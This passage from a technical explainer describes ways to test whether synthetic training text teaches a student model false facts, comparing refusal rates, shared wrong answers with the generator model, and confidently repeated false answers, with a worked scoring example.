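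Refusals and wrong answers should be counted separately. The largest SYNTH model declined to describe 67 percent of subjects that weren't in its source articles, compared with 7 percent for a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token. SYNTH was designed to produce this caution, and a fifth of its questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. If the student trained on the suspect text refuses more often, the text probably lacks some facts, but if it gives more wrong answers, the student may also have learned false facts from the text.

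Another sign is that the student gives the same wrong answers as the generator. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has a measure that suits this test. Each model answers a question five times, which makes 25 pairs of answers. The measure is

(pairs with the same wrong answer) ÷ (pairs with at least one wrong answer).

Suppose the generator answers "1873" three times, another wrong year once and the right year once, while the student answers "1873" three times and the right year twice. Of the 25 possible pairs of answers, nine share a wrong answer and two are entirely correct. Excluding the two correct pairs, the score is 9/23, or 39 percent. Both models may have picked up the error from the web, so a high score alone doesn't prove that the suspect text caused the student's error. If a student trained without that text scores much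 lower on the same questions, the text is the likely cause.

The student may also repeat one false answer confidently. To test for this, the developer can ask each student every question 20 times and count the questions that get the same wrong answer at least 18 times. The student trained on the suspect text should not have many more of these questions than the other student. Wilson and colleagues saw a related difference between two runs that used the same problems in the same order. The gap between how often the model agreed with its own majority and how often it was right grew from 9 to 15 percentage points with majority answers as labels, but stayed at 9 to 10 with correct labels. If only one student gives a confident false answer, the developer can search the suspect text for that answer and remove every copy before the full training run.
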